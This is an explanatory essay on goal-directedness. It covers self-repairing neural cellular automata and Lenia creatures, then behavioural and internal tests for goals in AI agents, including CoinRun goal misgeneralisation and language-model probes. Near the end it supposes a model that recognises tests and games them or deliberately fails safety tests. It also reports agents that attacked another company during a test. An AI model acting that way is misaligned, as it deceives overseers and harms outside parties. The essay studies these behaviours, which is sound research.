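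A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state step by step, each according to its own state and those of its neighbours. In a neural cellular automaton, every cell uses the same small neural network to compute its next state, and training adjusts the network's weights until the whole grid forms a chosen pattern.

### The rule that every cell follows

The grid has 64 by 64 cells, and each cell's state is a list of 16 numbers, called channels. Three channels give the cell's red, green and blue values. The fourth, alpha, gives its opacity and marks whether it is alive. The other twelve are hidden channels with no fixed meaning, and training determines how the cells use them. Mordvintsev and colleagues compare them to chemical concentrations or electric potentials.

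Each time step has four parts:

1. The cell senses its neighbourhood. For every channel, it takes in its own value, a horizontal gradient and a vertical gradient. The horizontal gradient is the sum of the three values to its right minus the sum of the three to its left, with the middle row counting double. Engineers call this a Sobel filter. Sixteen channels with three readings each give 48 numbers.
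2. The network calculates a change. The 48 numbers go into a layer of 128 units, each of which computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero. A second layer turns the 128 results into 16 numbers, one change for each channel. The network has about 8,000 weights. Those in the second layer start at zero, so untrained cells do nothing.
3. Chance decides which cells update. Each cell has a 50 per cent chance of adding the change to its state and otherwise stays as it was, so the cells don't need a shared clock.
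4. Empty cells lose their contents. If neither a cell nor any of its eight neighbours has an alpha above 0.1, the program sets all 16 of its channels to zero. The pattern can therefore grow only outwards from living cells.

If *s* stands for a cell's 16 channels, *p* for its 48 readings, *f* for the network and *m* for a random number that is either 1 or 0, the update before the check for empty cells is

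s(t + 1) = s(t) + m × f(p(t))

Growth starts from one living cell in the middle of the grid, with its three colour channels at 0 and the other thirteen at 1. In each round of training, the program runs the grid for a random number of steps between 64 and 96. It then calculates the error, or loss, as the average squared difference between the cells' first four channels and the corresponding values in the target picture, leaving out the hidden channels. The program works backwards through all the steps to find how a small change in each weight would have changed the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

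Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026) rebuilt the model in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, using a 40-by-40-cell lizard on a slightly larger grid. They trained it for 10,000 rounds on batches of eight runs, using Adam, a common method of adjusting weights, with a learning rate of 0.002.

### Growing, persisting and regenerating

Mordvintsev and colleagues first trained grids only to grow the picture from the seed. The grids did so, but afterwards some patterns died out, some kept growing without limit, and a few happened to be almost stable.

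A simple calculation shows what had gone wrong. Suppose that the finished picture has a small error of 0.01, and that every further run of the same length multiplies the error by *a*. After *n* further runs, the error is

0.01 × aⁿ

After five runs, the error grows to 2.4 if *a* is 3, which destroys the lizard, but shrinks to 0.0003 if *a* is 0.5. Training scored each grid only once, before *a* had any effect, so nothing kept *a* below 1.

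In the second experiment, the researchers kept a pool of 1,024 states, initially all copies of the seed. In each round, the program drew a batch from the pool, ran it, adjusted the weights and put the resulting states back. Many runs therefore started from lizards that earlier runs had finished, so a rule that let errors grow got a high loss. This pushed *a* below 1, which made the lizard an attractor. Running each grid for much longer would have had a similar effect, but working backwards through all the steps would have taken far more memory.

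Early in training, the pool also contained half-grown and misshapen lizards, so training adjusted the weights to correct these too. The program replaced the worst state in each batch with a fresh seed so that the rule could still grow a lizard from the beginning.

These grids kept their pictures, and the researchers then damaged three of them by removing different halves of the pattern or cutting a square from the middle. The lizard regrew well, although its training had included no deliberate damage. Training a grid to maintain its pattern doesn't guarantee regrowth, because an attractor can correct small errors without correcting the loss of half the pattern. Other grids may leave the damage unrepaired, grow uncontrollably or disintegrate.

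The third experiment enlarged the basin of attraction, the set of states from which the grid develops into the lizard. In each batch of eight states, the program replaced the worst with a seed and erased a random circle from each of the three best. Grids trained this way repaired wounds much more reliably, including rectangular ones that were not used in training. Repair was strongest in the central area, according to the captions of the online demonstration. The evidence for these results is animations of a few grids, not counts of successes and failures. No grid can recover after every living cell is erased, because the fourth part of the rule keeps an empty grid empty.

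### A small wound and a large response

Masumori and colleagues trained eight such grids, each with about 500 living cells, and looked at what happened inside them during repair. Even when the lizard looked still, the hidden channels of some cells kept fluctuating. The fluctuations continued when every cell updated at every step, so random updating did not cause them. The attractor is therefore a region that the grid keeps moving within, rather than a single fixed state.

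When the researchers erased a circle with a radius of five cells, the state of the whole grid moved far from this region and took hundreds of steps to return. Cells far from the wound also changed, some only after a delay. To test whether these distant changes mattered, the researchers blocked all small updates outside a zone around the wound but allowed larger ones. Repair was significantly worse when the zone had a radius of 13 cells or less. At 14 cells, when the zone covered about 74 per cent of the living cells, the difference was no longer significant.

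The paper concludes that repair depends on activity across most of the body. The cutoff is less exact than it looks, because a test on eight grids could miss a small effect. Blocking small updates may also disrupt the lizard pattern's normal maintenance as well as its repair.

Still, the result gives biologists a reason to be cautious about treating a body-wide response to a wound as a sign that the body compares itself with a plan. In this grid, each cell senses only its eight neighbours, and a wound affects distant cells only through the cells in between.

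### Changing what grows

A grid can recover after someone erases many of its cells' states, but it usually can't tolerate haphazard changes to its weights, according to *On Growth and Form, and Function* (Hartl, Montero and colleagues, 2026). This suggests that the weights encode the lizard. The network has about 8,000 weights, which is enough to do so, since a picture of 40 by 40 cells with four values each contains 6,400 numbers. But every cell uses all of the weights wherever it is, so they are not a picture of the lizard, and the way to find out what they make is to run the grid.

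In 1917 the biologist D'Arcy Thompson drew a square grid over the outline of one fish and showed that stretching or bending the grid could give the outline of a related species. He couldn't explain which changes in development would do this. Hartl and colleagues looked for such changes in a neural cellular automaton that grows a blue fish. Its network has 12,416 adjustable numbers. They kept these fixed and trained two corrections, one for width and one for height. Only 320 numbers specify each correction, but it alters weights throughout the network. Changing a correction's strength makes the fish larger or smaller in that direction.

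The researchers trained the corrections on five widths and five heights, but the corrections also worked for sizes in between and somewhat beyond. More surprisingly, the same corrections resized a lizard and a fire extinguisher, whose networks shared a common base with the fish's. The researchers also looked for a general correction that would let a grid regenerate, but their first attempts failed.

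Resizing the fish resembles turning a thermostat's dial in that a small change inside the system alters the end state. But the change is made to the model's weights, which correspond to genes. It is therefore more like breeding a larger fish than like giving a planarian a second head, which Levin's laboratory did without changing the worm's genes.

A colour-changing gecko is a closer parallel to the worms. In *Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata*, Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues (2026) studied a grid that grows a green gecko. One signal turns the gecko blue and the next turns it green again, with no change to the weights. After 2,000 rounds of training, the gecko could turn blue but not back to green. By 4,000 rounds, the grid's state moved in a loop between two attractors, one for each colour.

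When the researchers erased the middle of the blue gecko, it healed into the green one. Attractors easily explain this, because the damage moved the grid into the green gecko's basin. The experiment showed that the grid does not always restore the body it had before an injury, which nobody could have learned by injuring only green geckos.

Other models also use the cells' states to determine what grows. *A New Kind of Network?* (2026) describes one whose hidden memory channels let the same seed grow into several different shapes. Hartl and colleagues note that researchers have also hijacked trained grids by interfering with the cells' states. So an experimenter can redirect growth by changing cells' states even when the original target is in the weights. Similarly, redirecting a planarian's growth by changing voltage doesn't show that the voltage pattern had stored the original body.

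### Models of biology and tools for medicine

The method is now used for much more than growing images of lizards. *Applications of Neural Cellular Automata* (Lemke, Ihm and colleagues, 2026), a review with a cutoff of August 2026, found 396 relevant papers, with a growing share on medical imaging. In medical imaging, the grid starts with a scan instead of a seed, and the cells collectively label which parts of the scan belong to an organ, for example. These networks can be small enough to run on cheap hardware, and one version has only 68 parameters.

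Some variants also address an unrealistic feature of the original model, whose Sobel filters give every cell the same built-in left, right, up and down. In a "steerable" version, the cells set the direction of their own filters, and the same grid can grow its picture at different angles.

Hartl, Levin and Pio-Lopez (2025), in *Neural cellular automata*, regard these systems as a powerful framework for modelling biological self-organisation. Masumori and colleagues are more cautious and say that the systems are not realistic models of tissue repair. Their caution is justified, because the cells of the original model can't move, push one another or divide, and nothing in a developing animal works backwards through its growth to correct its genes. The model does resemble tissue in that many similar units, each with only local information, produce a definite shape and repair it.

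### Whose goal is the lizard?

Critics of agency can use these grids to argue that we don't need a goal of the whole to explain how the lizard repairs itself. Every cell follows a local rule, no cell's state contains the picture, and nothing in the running grid compares the lizard with a target. They could add that perhaps we don't need such a goal to explain how a salamander regrows a leg either.

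The argument is right about the running grid, but it leaves out how the grid was trained. During training, a program compared the whole grid with the whole picture thousands of times, and the weights are the result. The local rule explains what each cell does next, but any explanation of why the cells have this rule, and not one that makes a fish, has to mention the lizard. DiFrisco and Gawne could accept this, since they explain the goals of organisms by natural selection, and training plays a similar role here. But training history is an imperfect guide to what a grid will do, because the lizard in the second experiment could repair large wounds that were not part of its training.

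A system that runs on local rules can still be much easier to understand as a whole. Stovold and colleagues found a simple pattern with two attractors when each point in their analysis represented the state of the whole grid, but many small clusters that were hard to interpret when each point represented one cell. They attribute the difference to the loss, which scored the entire grid. But the useful description here is in terms of attractors rather than a goal of restoring the previous body, because the attractors explain why a blue gecko heals into a green one and that goal would not.

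The lizard was certainly a goal of the people who built the model, but the trained grid has no access to the target picture and would keep repairing itself if someone deleted the file. The grid also doesn't pursue exactly what the loss measured, which was how well it matched a picture of an upright lizard in the middle of the grid. Because the rule is the same everywhere, a lizard moved five cells to the left should stay there, although it would then match the target badly. When Mordvintsev and colleagues rotated the Sobel filters, the same weights grew a tilted lizard.

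The shape of a lizard could count as the grid's goal under a minimal definition, in which a goal is an end state that a system's own activity tends to restore. But the grid is more like a ball settling in a bowl than a thermostat, because no part of it measures the lizard and compares it with a setpoint. Training shapes the states the grid settles into, called attractors, and the signal that changes the gecko's colour moves the grid from one attractor to another. The grid also falls short of Moreno and Mossio's standard for having goals of its own, because the computer preserves the weights and keeps running the rule whatever happens to the lizard. It is most accurate to attribute the goal to the people who gave the grid its attractor.

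The answer could be different for a system that keeps learning. In Sakana AI's *Petri Dish Neural Cellular Automata*, several automata grow in one simulated world, and each continually adjusts its weights to grow more. The measure of success remains part of the running system, so it is more natural to call growth the system's goal, although people chose that goal.

### Creatures that turn away

Lenia, a continuous cellular automaton that Bert Chan introduced in 2019, involves no training, so critics can't object to it on that ground as they can to the lizard pattern. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1. At every step, a fixed function of *U*, a weighted average of the values around the cell, determines whether the cell's value rises or falls. Certain starting patterns produce blobs that keep their shape and glide across the grid, which researchers call creatures.

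Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, tested how four of these creatures respond to regions they can't sense. The researchers hid parts of the grid, so that nearby cells had to average over the visible cells alone. They built ten environments with differently shaped hidden regions and started each creature in the middle, facing each of 360 directions in turn. Three of the creatures tended to turn away from hidden regions or travel along their edges. The fourth usually died when it met one. The researchers call the avoidance "agnosiophobia", or fear of the unknown.

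This looks purposeful, and nobody designed or trained the creatures to do it. A second experiment makes it unlikely that creatures turn both ways and only those that turn away survive to leave long tracks. The researchers hid a three-by-three patch of cells at each point of a creature's body. Hiding a patch on the right side generally made the creature turn left, and hiding one on the left generally made it turn right. In one species, no patch was deadly, and the few that destroyed its shape lay along its midline, so selective survival can't explain why it turned away from patches on its sides.

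The maps from this experiment suggest that the creatures make large turns while recovering their shape. The places where a hidden patch caused the largest turns were next to places where it killed the creature or permanently changed its form. Large turns also happened only when the creature's shape became badly distorted and took a long time to recover. The shape is an attractor, but it can face any direction, so a disturbed creature can return to its old shape with a new heading. The creature that usually died was vulnerable along most of its front, so it was often beyond recovery before it could turn.

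"Fear of the unknown" is a doubtful name for this behaviour. Suppose that a cell near the front of a creature has an average of 0.15, and that a quarter of the weight in this average comes from empty cells. If the researchers hide those cells, the average over the rest is

U = 0.15/0.75 = 0.20

The cell receives a higher average, as it would if there were more active cells around it. Nothing in the creature detects that information is missing. An experimenter could test this by raising the average by the same amount without hiding anything. If the creature turned in the same way, it would be responding to the higher average rather than to the missing information.

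Cool and colleagues think that the creatures' more basic goal may be to preserve their shape. They note that Heylighen, who limits goals to systems far from equilibrium, would have to exclude Lenia because it has no obvious counterpart to energy. They would prefer a single scale that ranks systems, including the ball in a bowl, by the complexity of their attractors. But all four creatures tend to return to their shape, and only three avoid hidden regions. We can predict whether a creature will turn in time from a map of its sensitive spots, but not from its goal of keeping its shape.

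The shapes' persistence is also less surprising than the avoidance, because people searched through many rules and starting patterns to find stable creatures, and Cool and colleagues picked four stable ones from Chan's catalogue. That search was a kind of selection for lasting shapes, but not for steering.

### Inferring goals from repair

Self-repair is not enough to show that a tissue stores its final shape, because the simulated lizard repairs itself without any such record in its cells' states. The lizard also repairs unfamiliar kinds of wounds and responds to a wound across its whole body, and the simulated gecko keeps a new colour after a brief signal, so these behaviours are not enough to establish a stored target in tissue either. Behaviour that looks like the pursuit of safety also needs careful interpretation, because work on Lenia suggests that it may be a side effect of how a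 shape recovers.

The grids show that local rules can be enough for repair, but they don't show that animals rely on such rules alone. Real cells are much more complex than the cells in these grids, and real tissue might well hold a record of its target shape, which the grids lack. Evolution may also have put information about the whole body into the genes, as training put information about the lizard's shape into the weights. That would explain why an animal restores the usual shape of its species, but it would not so easily explain a carved xenobot that restored its C shape after new injuries.

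Neural cellular automata could also provide an alternative to the stored-target explanation in experiments on living tissue. Researchers could train a grid on records of how a tissue grows and heals after common injuries, then use it to predict the outcomes of injuries left out of the training data. They would have to make these predictions before the experiments, because a grid with thousands of weights can be fitted to almost any result afterwards. The most useful injuries to test would be those where the two explanations predict different outcomes, such as the test suggested earlier of moving a tadpole's jaw, eye and nostril together.

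## Testing AI systems for goals

AI researchers can read every number inside a neural network, copy the network, damage one copy and compare it with the other, which no biologist can do with a flatworm. But training sets those numbers, and researchers can't tell from reading them what the network will pursue. They have therefore developed their own tests for goals, mostly without borrowing from biology, though some closely resemble arguments about cheetahs and bacteria.

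### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from Dennett's intentional stance and compares two ways of predicting a system: as a device, which reacts to each input, or as an agent, which acts to maximize something. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because a wish to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is easier to predict as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot, while the device description is a huge list of weights. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple.

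If the two descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a system is an agent after an observer has watched its path:

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose each move from the previous move and the contents of the next cell, which allows more than 10^14 rules. An agent took a shortest route to one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The odds were roughly 300 million to 1 that the triangle was a device when it ran in circles for 25 steps, and about 940 to 1 that it was an agent when it went straight to a balloon. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the device rules fit that path even less well.

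The result depends on which models the observer compares. In one run the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The device model predicted this path better than an agent model with one fixed goal, and the agent model did better only when its agents could switch goals. A critic could also improve the device model, for instance by giving the devices a memory of the whole map. A high probability therefore means only that an agent model predicts the path better than these particular devices do.

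### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as any agent could, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) if its actions had different effects.

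In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares. It moves the way it chose 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. Now suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. Choosing left is now the better option, with a probability of 0.70. A mouse that is after the cheese should switch to choosing left once it has had time to learn about the ice, while a mouse with a mere habit of choosing right will carry on. This puts the first of Walsh's counterfactuals to the test.

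A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say the same about trained networks. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but a network whose weights no longer change generally would not adapt. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, which is close to what DiFrisco and Gawne say about organisms and natural selection.

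The definition also excludes the bacterium *E. coli*, although its evolving lineage might count as an agent. If a mutation made the cell's motors respond to CheY in reverse, the cell would swim away from food, and nothing in its chemotaxis machinery would correct this. Language models are harder to classify because, even if its weights are fixed, a model can learn from its instructions or from the results of its own moves that "left" now means "right". An experimenter could swap the two commands without warning and count how many moves the model needs to adjust.

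### Scoring choices against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a certain goal. A utility function, U, represents the goal by giving each outcome a number. Their model of a system with that goal makes better options more likely but otherwise assumes as little as possible. For a single decision, the probability of choosing option *d* is

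p(d) = exp(β × U(d)) / sum of exp(β × U) over all the options

Here U(d) is the utility to expect from *d*, and β describes how reliably the system picks the better option. If β is 0, it chooses at random. The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

MEG = max over β of E[log p(d) − log(1/n)]

where *n* is the number of options, E is the average over the choices that the system really makes, and the logarithm is the natural one. For a series of decisions, the terms inside the brackets are added up, and the model of each decision takes later ones into account.

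Take a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, with a utility of 1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The best value of β is log 2, which makes the model's probability exactly 0.8. The score is then

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative, though MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could put a minus sign on such a mouse's score.

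The score depends partly on how easy the goal is. On a grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and scored the best possible behaviour for each target. The score for reaching the target fell as the target grew, because more ways of behaving would have done well.

Like K, however, MEG compares a system with chance. A toy mouse that a magnet pulls to the cheese every time would score 0.69, the same as the perfect live mouse. To distinguish the two, a test must either include a rival model that treats the system as a device, as Orseau and colleagues do, or change the environment, as Kenton and colleagues propose.

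The score also depends on which outcomes researchers choose to measure. MacDermott and colleagues point out that scoring a language model on the text it produces would be uninformative. Any system that always gives the same answer to the same question gets the maximum score for that answer, because some utility function assigns the highest value to exactly those words. It would make more sense to score an outcome outside the text, such as whether a program the model writes runs. A low score would still not show that the model lacks goals, because it might be pursuing an outcome that nobody measured.

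### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to play the game, rewarding it only for getting the coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The network became good at the game, but when the researchers put the coin in random places, the network generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

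Before the coin was moved, this agent already passed a simple version of James's criterion. A program generated the levels, so the obstacles differed, and the agent varied its route while reaching the same place. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level required the same moves, so every success fit both goals equally well. More levels of the same kind would not have distinguished them, although an observer who knew about the reward would naturally have said that the goal was the coin. Varied routes can show that a system is heading for something without showing what it is. Moving the coin separated two things that had always gone together, as Adler's tubes did for *E. coli*.

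Counting successes is not enough, even when the coin is moved. According to *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in this way still got the coin in 59 per cent of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, because the coin is often on the way. *CoinRun* suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. It did not seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it.

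"The end of the level" may also be the wrong description of the goal. The agent might have been heading for the wall behind the coin, or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments and found that moving right fitted better. A rule such as "go right and jump over anything in the way" could produce much of this behaviour, so it would also help to test the agent on levels where it must first go a long way left to reach the end. The researchers' maze experiments come closer to such a test. They trained another agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to that corner, which in a maze often requires moving away from it first.

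Small changes in training can prevent the mistake. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere. Someone watching agents trained with and without such changes in the original levels probably could not have predicted this difference, because both would have done well there.

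Langosco and colleagues use Orseau's comparison to define this failure, which they call goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when a system gets little reward in a new environment, but an agent model still predicts its behaviour better than a device model does. An agent that fell into every pit would also get little reward, but it would be failing through lack of ability. The infants who reached for a toy in the wrong place may have failed for the same reason.

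### Tests on language-model agents

Language-model agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions, sees the results and chooses again. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate such an agent's effort from its ability. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has to pursue the goal it has been given:

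GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement of a block is off by about 10 per cent, so averaging several measurements gives a better estimate. The researchers first had the model estimate the height of one block as a separate task. From its errors, they calculated how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully when building. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If the model's measuring skill would allow 16.8 cm but its towers average 16.2 cm, it has gained 1.2 cm over random choice out of a possible 1.8 cm, so its score is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

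Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025, with each task run 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, then built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four kinds of task, which suggests that the score measures something more general than skill at one puzzle.

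Another test measured something like persistence. The model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower fell when it reached a certain height, and the model could then rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, models that scored higher on the other tests were more likely to rebuild. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

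All of these models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those models often made up the results of their own actions. A more lasting limitation is that the test covers only the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that measured each block once might have been pursuing those goals very well. A low score is therefore evidence that a model isn't fully pursuing the goal it was given, but not that it lacks goals.

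Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The 300 grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes, and the model attempted each one ten times.

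The average share of moves that followed a shortest route fell from 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on the largest. It was 100 per cent on open floors and 67 per cent in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so unlike the CoinRun agent, the model had not simply learned to favour one direction.

It would have been useful to compare the model with a fixed rule that always steps towards the goal square. Such a rule is perfect on an open floor and gets worse as walls are added, which is the pattern the model showed. In a maze corridor, only two directions are open, so guessing between them is right about half of the time, and 67 per cent is less impressive than it looks. A better sign of goal-directedness came from small grids where a locked door blocked the way. The model had to fetch a key first,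 and it did so and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. The fixed rule would have failed whenever the key lay in the direction away from the goal.

Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. With the key present, it reached the goal 71 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent on the same grid without a key.

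### Looking for the goal inside

Arghal and colleagues also looked for the kind of inner representation that Okasha thinks a real goal may require. They trained a smaller network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It often missed walls, but the positions it predicted for the model and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

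This blurred map could explain some of the model's mistakes. Across the test conditions, an average of 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. It is hard to say how much of this is due to chance, because when a goal lies diagonally across an open floor, two of the four possible moves are correct. Many wrong moves would therefore count as correct even on a very inaccurate map.

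The probe is also limited evidence about goals. The map was in the model's instructions, so it isn't surprising that the model's activity reflects where the goal square is, and it might do the same if the model were told to avoid that square. An experimenter could keep the grids the same and change only the instruction, sending the model to the goal square in some runs and to the key in others. Activity that followed whichever object the model was told to reach would be a much better candidate for a representation of a goal.

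A second probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves. It predicted the next move correctly 42 per cent of the time just before the model began to reason about its move, and 66 per cent of the time after the reasoning. But it was most likely to predict the first five moves correctly before the reasoning, when it did so 7 per cent of the time. Random guessing would do this about 0.1 per cent of the time, though that is a weak comparison because the model often repeats its previous move. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the wider layout towards the next step.

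Arghal and colleagues also made a first attempt to rewrite the supposed goal inside the model, by copying in activity from runs in which the model or the goal square was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they did this in all of its layers at once, and only at the positions of the grid text or just before the answer. Changing a single layer where the probe had read the map had no effect. Arghal and colleagues can say exactly what they rewrote, which Levin's laboratory can't do when it redirects the growth of planarians, but they haven't yet found a small change that redirects the model.

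### What does not carry over from biology

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of goals, so what a model says about its own goals is weak evidence. DiFrisco and Gawne allow that a researcher can learn people's goals by asking them, but a model trained on such answers could produce similar ones whether or not anything inside it matched them. This training also makes a model's behaviour harder to interpret. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the useless key attracted their model because keys usually mean progress in games. Getting the key might then be a goal that competes with the one in the instructions, or the model might just be continuing a familiar kind of story. Replacing the key with an unfamiliar symbol that had the same description would help show how much the word "key" matters.

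Training on human text also makes it harder to place a language model on Levin's spectrum of persuadability. A model often changes its behaviour when someone gives it a reason, which would place it near people. But it learned from text in which people respond to reasons, so its response may reveal little about whether it works as people do. It is also hard to give a model an obstacle that is new to it. A biologist can be fairly sure that no planarian's ancestors lived in water full of barium, but few researchers could be as sure that a model's training data contains nothing like their puzzle. Even a generated puzzle may still follow a familiar pattern.

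A capable model might work out that it is being studied and act accordingly, which a frog under a physiologist's jar can't do. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with unwanted goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, if that served those goals. Suppose the CoinRun agent could recognise test levels and had learned that people retrain agents that miss the coin. It might then fetch the coin in every test and run to the end of the level everywhere else. More tests of the same kind would make observers more confident in the wrong answer. Researchers can make tests look more like ordinary use and compare behaviour in the two, but the comparison fails if the model can still tell them apart. This is a strong reason to want evidence from inside the system, since AI researchers have far better access to a model's internals than biologists have to an organism's.

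### Which part has the goal?

People can easily credit the wrong part of an AI system with a goal, as Bourrat and Barron warn about organisms. A trained network produces the words of an assistant with a certain character, or persona. Another program may connect the network to a web browser and a file system, and many copies may work together. Someone who says that "the AI" wants something could mean the network, the persona, the network together with its tools, or the group of copies.

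Even the CoinRun network is not a clear case. Its actor chooses the moves, and its critic estimates the reward still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different stand-ins for the coin. The actor went right, while the critic assigned high value to a particular location. Someone who examined only the critic would have wrongly predicted where the agent would go.

In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues, including Levin (2026), find a similar problem with xenobots. They argue that a xenobot's boundary is unclear because the experimenters and the design software are part of the system that produces it. This argument seems to go too far for a xenobot in a dish, which would keep swimming if the experimenters left. It is more convincing for an AI agent that stops for instructions every few minutes, because its user may supply much of the direction.

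Replacing one part at a time would help locate a goal. If an agent pursues the same goal under several personas, the goal probably doesn't belong to the persona. If it pursues that goal only with one set of instructions, whichever network is running, the goal more likely belongs to the instructions. To test a group, one could start fresh copies of the agents on the same task but stop them from exchanging messages. If a goal disappears when the messages stop, it depends on the group, much as Levin says that a tissue's goals depend on the connections between its cells.

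In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an inquiry into a group of OpenAI agents that had attacked another company during a test. METR tried to establish what the agents were aiming for. An aim that fits what such a group did might belong to each agent, or to a few agents whose messages the others followed. It might also describe only the combined result, as "making copies" describes what xenobots do to loose cells. The difference matters in practice, because retraining the network might not prevent another attack if the aim arose from the way the agents communicated.

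### Shared navigation or borrowed goals

*Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2026), which Levin also co-wrote, argues that organisms and AI systems do fundamentally the same thing. Both move through a space of possibilities, reducing an error as they go, and revise their internal map of that space as they learn. A goal is a target position in the space, and competence is the ability to reach it from many starting points. A planarian in barium moves through the space of possible gene activity, and a language model moves through a space of language in which nearby points have related meanings.

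The comparison is useful where someone can name the target. For Arghal's model the target is a square on a grid, and an experimenter can move the square or block the way to it. But it is unclear what the target would be for a language model writing a paragraph. Hartl and colleagues could say that the model improves its representation of the text layer by layer. That is a kind of movement, but so is a ball rolling into a bowl. The training program compared the model's output with a correct answer, but the finished model normally doesn't, and neither does the self-repairing lizard.

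In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) take the opposite view of where goals come from and, like Moreno and Mossio, tie goal-directedness to self-maintenance. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all return to a stable state, but López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that only the cell produces the standard by which returning counts as success, whereas a conventional artefact gets its purpose from a user or designer. For agency, they also require the organism to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. They don't rule out artificial agents in principle, and they want their criteria to be testable on artificial systems as well as cells.

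The CoinRun agent is an awkward case for the claim that an artefact's goals come from outside it. Its designers wanted it to get the coin and rewarded nothing else, and nobody wanted it to run past the coin to the end of the level. If running right was its goal, that goal came from training, but no person chose it. The agent could still get past new obstacles to reach the end of the level, which makes its behaviour unlike an ordinary malfunction, such as a thermostat holding the wrong temperature, where there is usually no similar ability.

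A better reply from defenders of the self-maintenance view is that nothing is at stake for the agent, since the computer keeps running whether the character reaches the end of the level or falls into a pit. This is a good reason to deny that the agent cares about the end of the level or benefits from reaching it, but it gives us no reason to expect the agent to stop for the coin. Someone predicting what an AI system will do can therefore use the tests described here without first deciding whether its goals are its own in this stronger sense.

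An AI system could come closer to meeting the stronger standard if it earned money and spent it on the computers that kept it running, because it would then be acting to maintain itself, at least in part. It would still depend on people to make the chips and supply the power. Dependence alone can't disqualify it, because a tapeworm meets the standard even though it relies on its host for food and shelter. But a tapeworm continually rebuilds its own body, and no current AI system does anything comparable.
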